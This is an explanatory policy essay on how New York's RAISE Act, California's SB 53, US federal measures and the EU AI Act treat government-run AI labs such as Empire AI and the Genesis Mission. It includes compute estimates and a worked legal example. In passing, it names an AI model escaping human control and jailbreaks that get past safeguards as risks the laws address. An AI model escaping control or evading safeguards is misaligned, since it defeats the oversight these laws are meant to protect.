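# Exempting Government-Run AI Labs from Safety Rules

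## What counts as a government-run AI lab, and what would an exemption remove?

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies that train the largest AI models to publish safety plans and promptly report serious incidents to the state. The act exempts one laboratory by name, Empire AI, a research consortium with a state-owned computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Should a lab be exempt from safety rules because a government owns or funds it, when a private company doing the same work would have to follow them?

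A public lab is an AI laboratory that a government runs, owns or mainly pays for. A government-run lab is a public lab that an agency operates, either directly or through a contractor. A safety obligation is a legal duty meant to prevent serious harm from AI, such as a duty to test a model, guard it against theft or report accidents. These duties mostly concern general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and which can do many tasks, including some that nobody planned. New York and California apply theirs to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

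### The kinds of public lab

Ownership, staffing and funding often come apart, so a lab can be public in one respect and private in another.

In an agency lab, the researchers are government employees. Only one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, works this way. Contractors run the other 16. The department owns the site and funds the work, while a university or company employs the scientists. At Argonne, the employer is a subsidiary of the University of Chicago.

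All 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, a programme created by an executive order in November 2025. The department says the programme aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed a further $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

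Private companies supply much of the AI in this public programme. The mission's software agents run on frontier models from US companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*. Arcee AI, also a private company, is building the mission's own model, Genesis-Science-1. It makes open-weight models, which means that anyone may download the numbers that make up the trained model. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company finds the computing power, curates the data and does the training, while scientists at the national laboratories supply material, define the tasks and check the results. The law may therefore treat a private company as the developer of a model that carries a federal programme's name, in which case an exemption for government bodies would not cover it.

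Empire AI is a university consortium. Under the New York State Legislature's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), the state owns the research institute in Buffalo, and a not-for-profit corporation builds and manages it. The ten members include the two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, and private institutions such as Columbia and Cornell, and the consortium has more than $500 million in public and private backing, according to Governor Hochul's office's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*. Researchers queue for time on a shared computer to run their own projects, rather than working on a single programme as they might in a laboratory. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI powers bold new research at UB* (2025) describes one Buffalo team that models blood flow in the brain and another that is training a language model to answer questions about farming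 and climate.

Switzerland has used a similar arrangement to train a general-purpose model from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team published the weights, the code and the means of rebuilding the training data. A year later, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the models had passed four million downloads but that weaknesses on key tasks still held them back.

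State-owned and state-backed institutes look more like companies, with permanent staff and a line of models. Examples include Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the Intern models. Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, mainly test models that others have built.

### What a lab could be excused from

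New York's RAISE Act centers on catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

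| Safety obligation | Who owes it | What an exemption takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, covering risk thresholds, precautions and the use of outside assessors | Large frontier developers | A public standard to hold the lab to |
| Set out, in that framework, how the lab secures unreleased model weights | Large frontier developers | A check on protection against theft |
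| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, every three months unless the two sides agree otherwise | Large frontier developers | Official sight of models that never leave the building |
| Publish a report with each new release | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Basic facts about the model and its intended uses |
| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Early warning |
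| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | A legal reason to trust what the lab tells the public |
| File a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | A record of who answers for the model |

Internal use means use of a model inside the organisation that built it. For a lab that never releases anything, most of the risk comes from internal use, and the report on new releases hardly matters.

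A legislature could lift any of these duties separately. For a lab that does secret work, the natural one to lift is publication, because a regulator can still read a confidential copy. New York already lets developers redact passages to protect national security, and its freedom-of-information law does not cover incident reports or summaries of internal risk. Excusing anyone from securing model weights is harder to justify, because a thief who copies the weights has the model, regardless of who paid to train it.

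New York's exemption lifts every requirement, but few of them may have applied to Empire AI anyway. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and Empire AI's backing comes to roughly that sum over several years. If it trained a frontier model without the exemption, it would probably have to produce the release report and incident reports, and would have a duty not to mislead. The attorney general could not fine it under the act for violating these requirements, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

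A public lab that is exempt from an AI law still has to obey criminal law, export controls and the terms of its grants. None of these requires the lab to explain how it will notice that its model has become dangerous.

### How a law leaves a lab out

An exemption by status depends on what kind of organisation runs the lab. New York's RAISE Act binds a "person", a term the legislature limited to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A state or federal agency that trained a frontier model would therefore have no duties under the Act, even though no clause mentions agencies. Status is easy to check but has no connection with danger, so an agency stays outside the law no matter how capable its models become.

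An exemption by purpose depends on the activity. New York's accredited colleges and universities are exempt from the act to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, but a university that sold a chatbot could not count on the same protection. Governor Hochul made a similar exemption in July 2026, when her executive order paused state permits for new hyperscale data centres but excluded facilities used mainly for research, including Empire AI, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. An exemption by purpose fits the risk better than one by status when the activity is confined to that purpose. This is hard to establish with a general-purpose model, because the same weights can be used for a climate study and a commercial contract in one afternoon.

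A lab exempted by name does not have to meet any criteria. Empire AI stays exempt until the legislature changes the law, even if it changes its research or buys a computer a hundred times larger.

Thresholds exclude some labs without naming them. A lab that uses fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, and one with less than $500 million in revenue is not a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California uses the same revenue threshold. The computing threshold has the advantage that a lab that grows past it acquires duties without a new law. The revenue threshold works badly for public labs because an institute funded by appropriations and gifts can spend heavily on computing and sell almost nothing.

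Apertus gives some idea of how a lab below the threshold handles safety. The Swiss team ran standard safety tests, then tried by hand to get the model to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other things. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found nothing that they thought justified delaying the release. They also decided not to try to make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), reasoning that anyone with the weights could train the safeguards away and that whoever deploys the model must add protection. Both judgments are defensible, and the team explained them at length, but New York's rules would not have required it to make or publish either.

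Finally, a legislature can replace the general rules with a separate set of safety rules for the lab, which could be almost anything unless the law sets conditions on them. The RAISE Act allows a small substitution of this kind, with conditions, for any frontier developer. The state may designate a federal rule on incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to New York's own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead after declaring that it will. The developer must send the state copies of its reports, and breaking the federal rule counts as breaking New York's. The state must withdraw the option if the two rules are no longer substantially equivalent.

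In the case of Genesis-Science-1, an exemption for federal agencies would leave Arcee fully covered by the law, while an exemption for scientific research could release the company along with the laboratories. As for substitute rules, the Department of Energy has promised that people will approve decisions involving safety and security and that the model will not get blanket access to the department's systems. These precautions are sensible, but so far they amount to self-regulation, in which the body that runs a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its rules.

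### Whether any public lab is large enough yet

An exemption has practical effect only if the lab could otherwise come under the law, so the size of public training runs matters. A standard approximation puts the computation needed to train a language model at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four more are used to work out how to correct the parameter.

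The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about one sixteenth of the legal threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in more detail and got 6.74 × 10^24, about one fifteenth of the threshold.

Training time depends on the number of chips and on how much useful work each one does, which is always well below the manufacturer's peak figure. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 289 days. A hundred thousand need about 29 days. The assumed rate is a little high for public machines. The Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. The team's estimate for a repeat run, including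 overheads, is 90 days on 4,096 chips, which implies a rate closer to 2 × 10^14.

The table applies the higher rate to several public machines, on the unrealistic assumption that one training run gets the whole machine without interruption.

| Machine | AI chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Alpha, Buffalo | 192 | 41 years |
| Empire AI Beta, Buffalo | 288 | 27 years |
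| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 269 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 121 days |
| Solstice, Argonne (as announced in 2025) | 100,000 | 29 days |

The 27-year estimate is too long for Beta, which came online in August 2026, because its chips are newer and faster than the rate assumes. Governor Hochul's office put Beta's training capacity at 11 times that of the original Alpha, which had 104 chips. If that figure is right, the time falls to about seven years. The University at Albany's *Empire AI Beta* describes the machine as capable of training trillion-parameter models. A model of that size can fit on the machine, but training it on enough text to pass the threshold would still take years.

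Builders broke ground on Gamma, Empire AI's permanent centre, in November 2026, and Columbia expects the full system to be running in the first half of 2028. In its *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), commissioned by Friends of Empire AI, HR&Advisors expected Gamma to be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta. Such a machine would need between 14 months and a little over three years to reach 10^26, depending on how one rates Beta's chips.

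The building has room for more, since its design allows for up to 15 megawatts of computing, according to Buffalo Rising's *Gilbane Invites Local Contractors to Empire AI Opportunities & Awareness Session*. At around 1.7 kilowatts a chip, roughly what racks like Beta's draw, 15 megawatts could power about 8,800 chips, enough to reach the threshold within a year. Money is the tighter limit. Beta cost $40 million for 288 chips, or about $139,000 each including storage and other equipment. At that price, 8,800 chips would cost about $1.2 billion, more than double Empire AI's backing. With over 300 projects waiting for Beta alone, it is also hard to imagine the members giving the entire machine to one of them for a year.

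The Swiss are closer to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Apertus 2.0 is already in training on thousands of Alps chips for release in 2027, and it will be the largest model that the project's own infrastructure can train, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) put it at up to ten times the size of the first version, or 700 billion parameters. If every parameter worked on every token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^25 operations, and training on about 24 trillion would exceed the threshold. The true figure is probably much lower, because the formula counts only the parameters that are active at a time. Schlag, who co-leads the project, expected the new model to cost no more to run than the old one, which suggests that only a fraction of its parameters will be active.

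The same goes for Genesis-Science-1, which Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes as a model on the trillion-parameter scale. Arcee's previous large model activated only some of its parameters for each token. If Genesis-Science-1 activated 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold.

So New York's exemption probably doesn't free Empire AI from any rules now, and won't for at least a couple of years. At the national laboratories, by contrast, a machine of Solstice's announced size could pass 10^26 operations in a month, though whether it ever does depends more on priorities than on hardware.

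A lab can also get a frontier model with less work by adapting someone else's. The Genesis Mission's portfolio already includes frontier reasoning models tuned for the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency. The RAISE Act, on its most natural reading, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of its own on training. A lab that adds a little training to a company's finished model would not qualify, even though the resulting model may be as capable as any in the world.

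## How do American AI laws leave government labs out?

New York's and California's frontier AI laws have no separate chapter on government labs. A public lab's duties depend on how each law defines who is a "person", who has trained a model, what counts as revenue and which risks are catastrophic. The US Constitution gives federal labs further protection, which a state legislature cannot remove.

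### Who counts as a person in New York

New York's RAISE Act defines "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Because of the word "other", the corporations and associations earlier in the list are presumably nongovernmental too, so a court could not easily bring a state agency under the act by calling it an association.

Empire AI needed its own exemption because it is a not-for-profit corporation rather than an agency, and such a corporation is probably nongovernmental even when a state provides much of its funding. Among the universities, SUNY is a state institution and may already be outside the act, but Columbia is a private corporation and relies on the exemption for academic research.

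The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), limits the exemption for universities to academic research but places no such limit on Empire AI. If Columbia trained a frontier model and sold access to it, it would be a large frontier developer because its annual revenue is in the billions. Empire AI could sell the same access and remain exempt.

### What New York changed in 2026

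New York enacted a stricter version of the act on 19 December 2025, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The legislature replaced it the following March. The earlier text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had the same definition of "person" and an exemption for academic research, but it did not mention Empire AI.

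It also provided that if someone transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the duties. This took nothing away from a university that transferred a model. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explained the rule the same way. The National Law Review described universities as exempt only if they did not later transfer their rights to commercial entities, but the text doesn't support that reading.

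The amendment removed the transfer rule. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and a company that buys a finished model has done neither. Suppose a private university trains a model above the threshold as academic research, then sells it. The university might have to report on the sale, since selling a model isn't research, but the company that then runs the model for millions of customers would have no duties. Under the 2025 text, the company would have inherited the duties, but only if the university kept no rights to the model. Even that rule was easy to avoid, because universities usually license their inventions instead of selling them outright, and a company with only a licence would not have inherited the duties.

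The amendment also changed the definition of a large developer in a way that favours public labs. The 2025 text defined one as a developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Spending was calculated at market cloud prices, so a lab could not avoid the definition by owning its machine. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Almost any lab that exceeded the computing threshold would therefore have exceeded the spending threshold too, wherever its money came from.

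The current test is annual gross revenue above $500 million, and neither state defines gross revenue. American charities report gifts and grants as revenue on their tax returns, so a regulator could argue that appropriations count. A lab's lawyers would answer that revenue means sales because the test was designed for companies. Even under the regulator's reading, the law would miss many labs, because it counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab could receive a large appropriation, spend a year building its machine and start training after its income had fallen.

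### California's undefined person

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its duties on a "person" but does not define the word. California courts have traditionally held that general words like this do not cover public bodies if including them would infringe the government's sovereign powers.

The leading modern example is *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), in which the California Supreme Court considered whether schools were "persons" under a law against defrauding the government. The court held that public school districts were not, partly because the heavy damages would have interfered with their ability to provide education. It held that the law did apply to the private operators of charter schools, even though charter schools are part of the public school system.

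By the same reasoning, a not-for-profit AI consortium in California is almost certainly a "person" under SB 53. It is less clear whether a state agency or a University of California campus is one. One argument for including them is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report accidents, which hardly threatens a sovereign power. Another is that the legislature limited "person" to nongovernmental bodies in SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but left that limit out of SB 53 a year later. On the other hand, SB 53's findings discuss companies and industry practice, and a legislature that means to regulate the state usually makes that plain. The university has an extra argument for exemption, since the state constitution gives it considerable independence from the legislature. The case for including public bodies seems slightly stronger, and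 a public university would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

If the law applies to the University of California, the university would count as a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a frontier model, because its hospitals, tuition and grants bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. A new state institute with a far bigger computer but little revenue could have many fewer duties.

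California's AI safety law, SB 53, also makes no exception for academic research, as Morrison Foerster noted, or for CalCompute, the state's counterpart to Empire AI. The same act provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cloud that the state would place within the University of California if possible.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lawmakers raised the bill's threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, partly to make "large frontier developer" fit well-resourced developers. That would be a natural opportunity to propose a test based on spending.

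### Federal activity and federal contracts

Both states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. This narrows the risks that a covered developer has to consider, but it does not exempt federal labs. If the military lawfully uses a company's model in a cyberattack, the company need not treat the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk in its safety framework. It must still plan for theft of the model's weights or loss of control over the model, since neither is a lawful activity of the government.

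A company would also still have to report a breach of a model's weights or a loss of control that led to death or injury, even if it happened during federal work. These two kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not mention state governments, so a developer gets no benefit from it when a state agency uses its model.

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), addressed federal contracts in a two-part clause. The first part exempted a product or service from the bill's safety duties only to the extent that those duties would "strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If an intelligence agency's contract forbade a company to reveal that a model existed, the company would not have to publish a safety protocol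 for it, but would still have to guard the model's weights because that duty would not conflict with the contract.

The second part kept the exception from covering other uses of the same model. If the company later offered the model to hospitals, the duties applied to that use, even if a federal body had developed, trained or used the model first. But the bill placed the duties on whoever did the initial training, so a company that only released an agency's finished model might have avoided them.

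New York's drafters copied both halves into the State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) but dropped them before the bill passed. California kept a version of the first half in SB 53 and widened it. The old clause covered one section of the bill, but under the new one a federal contract overrides any part of the act that conflicts with it, including the protections for employees who report dangers.

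The agency and the developer write that contract themselves, so they could agree to secrecy terms that bar the developer from reporting an accident to California. The act would yield only where it conflicted with the contract, and a court might well refuse to extend the protection for federal secrets to the hospital version of a model, but SB 53 no longer has a sentence that settles the question.

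### A worked example

Suppose a state sets up a not-for-profit consortium and gives it $300 million a year. A company with $2 billion in revenue joins as a partner. Together they train a model in New York with 2 × 10^26 operations, then release it in New York and California. The consortium commissions the work and supplies the computer, and the company's engineers run the training.

Both partners count as "persons" under New York's and California's laws. If the state had used an agency instead of the consortium, New York's law would not cover the agency, but California's might.

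The consortium initiated the training and the company carried it out, so each meets the first half of the definition of a frontier developer. The second half requires that the person has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Both plausibly meet it here, since each can be said to have used the machine. That would be harder to argue if they had split a smaller run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally between two machines, because neither machine would reach 10^26 alone. New York's law could still count the partnership as one developer because it treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, but California's law has no such phrase.

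The next test is size. The company is large, but the consortium is not, even if its appropriations count as revenue. The exception is if the company controls the consortium, because the two would then be affiliates and the law would combine their revenues.

The table assumes that both partners count as having trained the model.

| Law | What the consortium owes | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
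| New York, for an ordinary state consortium | A release report, incident reports within 72 hours and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a safety framework, risk assessments in the release report, summaries of internal risk, a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| New York, if the consortium is Empire AI | Nothing | Everything in the row above |
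| California's SB 53 | A release report, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protection for certain employees who report dangers | The same, plus a safety framework, risk assessments in the release report and summaries of internal risk |
| SB 1047, had it become law | A safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours | The same |

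Neither state could fine the consortium for failing to file a report, since it is not a large developer, but its safety staff in California could still sue if it punished them for raising a concern. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have placed far heavier duties on the consortium than either law now does. It had no revenue test, and the run would cost about $280 million at the prices assumed above, well over the bill's $100 million minimum.

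The result could change if the company provides only money and chips, and the consortium's own staff initiate the project and do the training. The company has then probably not trained a model, so it does not count as a developer. If the consortium is Empire AI, which is exempt, New York has no developer to regulate, even if the contract gives the company first use of the model. The company cannot claim Empire AI's exemption for itself, but it can get much the same benefit by letting Empire AI train the model.

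A member university using Empire AI's shared computer would often be the one that trained the model, and then the exemption for academic research would matter more than the one for Empire AI. SB 1047 would have separately required the operator of a very large computing cluster to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, find out whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut the work down. The rule applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, many times that of Empire AI's present machine.

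### If models are dangerous, why exempt any?

While the RAISE Act was still a bill, eight industry and policy groups signed a letter against it, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The groups supported Empire AI but objected to exempting it. They asked why any models should be exempt if models are inherently dangerous, and they took the exemption as an implicit admission that the regulation was unnecessary.

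The first version of the bill and the version that passed in 2025 both exempt academic research but don't name Empire AI. The current law does name it, which makes the objection stronger.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, regarded it as aligned with Empire AI's research, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. That may explain why a legislator would support both, but not why Empire AI should be exempt from the bill.

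A better reply is that the act applies only above a computing threshold that Empire AI's current machine would need years to reach. Leaving out a lab that cannot yet build such a model implies nothing about companies that can. Exemptions also often result from bargaining, as California's revenue threshold did, so they are poor evidence of what lawmakers believe about risk.

This reply is a better defense of the law than of the exemption. The exemption makes no difference while Empire AI remains below the threshold, but once the consortium passes it, the exemption applies to the kind of model that the legislature set out to regulate. The coalition was right to see an inconsistency, but the legislature could remove it by repealing the exemption and keeping the law.

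### Why states can rarely regulate federal labs

A state can regulate its own agencies, but a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity limits its power over federal labs. Under the Constitution, federal law is supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has held that states may not control the federal government's operations. A state may not regulate the federal government directly, or single out the government or its contractors for worse treatment.

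In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted federal facilities, including army bases and a uranium plant, to obtain state air pollution permits. Congress had already told federal facilities to meet state pollution standards, but the court ruled that they did not need the permits because Congress had not clearly authorised the states to require them. The next year, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require federal facilities to get them. Congress can therefore waive federal facilities' immunity from state regulation, but only in clear terms.

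The immunity can extend to a private contractor. *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) concerned a worker injured at a federally owned uranium plant in Ohio that a company operated. The Supreme Court explained that states cannot directly regulate a federal facility doing federal work, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows it. Congress had allowed it in that case through a law on workers' compensation. Such permission has limits. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the court unanimously struck down a Washington law that made compensation easier to obtain for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium works, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors.

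Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and Lawrence Livermore in California both have private contractors. Each contractor would probably be a "person" under its state's AI law. But a contractor that trained a frontier model for the Department of Energy on the federal site would have a strong claim to immunity, and neither state could defeat that claim by changing a definition in its law.

A company that does federal work on its own premises has a much weaker claim to immunity from state law. States can generally apply neutral laws to federal contractors, even when this raises the government's costs. Arcee AI, which is training the Genesis Mission's model for the Department of Energy, could not expect immunity merely because its customer is federal.

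### What the federal government has asked of itself

The president can give orders to federal agencies without waiting for Congress. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies orders on computer security but not on testing AI models.

The order sets deadlines for agencies to strengthen the cyber defence of military and civilian systems, which could help protect model weights on a government computer. For frontier models, it provides for a classified test of cyber capabilities and a voluntary arrangement with "AI developers". A developer may ask whether its model is powerful enough to qualify and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

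The order does not define "AI developers" or mention models that the government builds. A national laboratory could perhaps volunteer, but nothing requires it to. The 30-day period also ends at a model's release, so it has little relevance to a model that stays inside the lab.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the same official set the standard and apply it. The federation proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, partly because they do not depend on AI companies for money. That is a good reason to trust their verdict on a company's model, but a weaker reason to trust their verdict on a government lab's model, because the government funds both the lab and the assessor.

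The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee.

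The government signed the Accord, but the commitments in it apply to companies. An agency lab could adopt the first three layers with little change, but it has no board of directors, so it would need another independent body for the fourth. The Accord covers public labs indirectly when they use a signatory's model, because the company has promised to monitor its models during deployment as well as training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that even then there is no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies are to work out standards among themselves.

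Congress has more power to regulate federal labs than the states do, because intergovernmental immunity does not protect those labs from federal legislation. By early December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would not by itself cover a model a lab kept for internal use. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

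Whether any of these bills would bind a government developer depends on how the final text defines a developer. If the definition doesn't mention government, it would probably exclude federal agencies. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. It held that the Postal Service could not use a procedure that lets any "person" challenge a patent. A federal bill that used "person" in its definition, as the state laws do, would therefore probably leave out an agency lab, even without adding "nongovernmental". It could still cover the contractors that run most of the national laboratories, because they are private bodies that Congress is free to regulate.

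## How do European and other laws treat government labs?

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers government bodies by default. Most of its duties fall on a "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines to include public authorities and agencies as well as companies. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the act applies to "all public and commercial actors". A public lab is therefore covered unless an exemption applies, and almost all the exemptions depend on what the AI is for. The main exemption based on an organisation's status is for foreign authorities and international organisations that cooperate with European police and courts.

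The act treats models separately from systems, which combine a model with other software to make something people can use, such as a chatbot. The provider of a general-purpose model normally has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

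That threshold is a tenth of New York's and California's, so public labs can reach it much sooner. At the rate used earlier, Switzerland's Alps would reach it in 27 days and Germany's JUPITER in 12 days. Empire AI's Beta would need about eight months instead of seven years. The first Apertus model fell only about a third short of the threshold. The EU also has no revenue test, so a lab funded by appropriations has the same duties as a company with the same model.

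The act also covers a provider outside Europe if it places its model on the European market. If Arcee AI offers Genesis-Science-1 there, Arcee will be a provider under the act. At the 1.8 × 10^25 operations assumed earlier, the American government's science model would be above the EU's threshold and far below New York's.

### Defence, science and testing

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body uses them. It also preserves member states' powers over national security, even when a state entrusts the work to a company. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. An amending law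 came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but all three exemptions are unchanged in the current text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but cannot override the articles, address exempt systems that get a second use. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, if someone uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, the act applies and that user must make sure the system complies. If a provider markets one system for both military and civilian purposes, the provider must comply from the start. The act still does not cover the armed forces' use of that system, or of any civilian system, according to the closing part of the recital reproduced by DATUREX.

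So a defence lab could build a targeting system without any duties under the act, but it would have duties if it offered the same system to the police, because law enforcement does not count as national security.

The boundary of national security is uncertain. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou compared the act with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The court treated security work that a government does entirely by itself as outside EU law, but applied EU law when a government imposed duties on private firms. The act's exemption is broader because it also covers private bodies. Vogiatzoglou wrote that a future ruling could bring the act back into line with those cases, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. An agency lab with its own staff and computers would be less exposed to such a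 ruling than one that compels companies to help it.

The recital on research, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the other two exemptions. Once a lab puts the result of its research into service or on the market, the ordinary rules apply. An AI system used to help with research also remains covered unless its developer made it specifically for science. For example, a company's general chatbot is still covered when a university laboratory uses it to summarise papers.

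### Can the EU fine a public lab?

How the law treats government labs depends partly on the country. Article 99(8) of the EU's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, requires each member state to decide how far its public authorities can face administrative fines. The EU's data protection law gives states the same choice. German law rules out data protection fines against public authorities, whereas the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million in 2022.

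The European Data Protection Supervisor can also directly fine the EU's own institutions and agencies, and the Commission can directly fine providers of general-purpose models, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101*. The Commission's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a public lab with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission's fining power does not expressly exclude public providers, although a government might argue that the choice left to member states should apply here too.

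A fine on a public lab mostly moves public money from one account to another, so it may not change the lab's behavior much. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or order its provider to withdraw it, which would be harder for a lab's director to ignore.

### Models that never leave the lab

The act does not state whether it covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that it usually does. The question matters a great deal for public labs because many may never release their most capable models.

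The argument is fairly simple for systems. The act covers a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A lab that gives its European staff an assistant built on its own model has therefore put a system into service. Pistillo found further support in the rules on users, under which anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority is a "deployer" with separate duties. The act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and that output might include research results that an American lab sends to colleagues in Europe.

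The EU AI Act is harder to apply to a government lab's models, because it covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company will usually release a model eventually, which ends the exclusion, but a public lab that never releases its models could remain exempt indefinitely.

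Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, which treats a provider's model as being on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Almost any serious internal use would meet this condition, because a model needs other software, permissions and access to computers to do much work. The contrary reading would also oddly apply the act to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models while leaving out the general-purpose models that pose the most danger.

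Under the same recital, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A public lab that uses its model only to plan experiments might qualify. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exception probably does not cover the models for which a lab would most want it.

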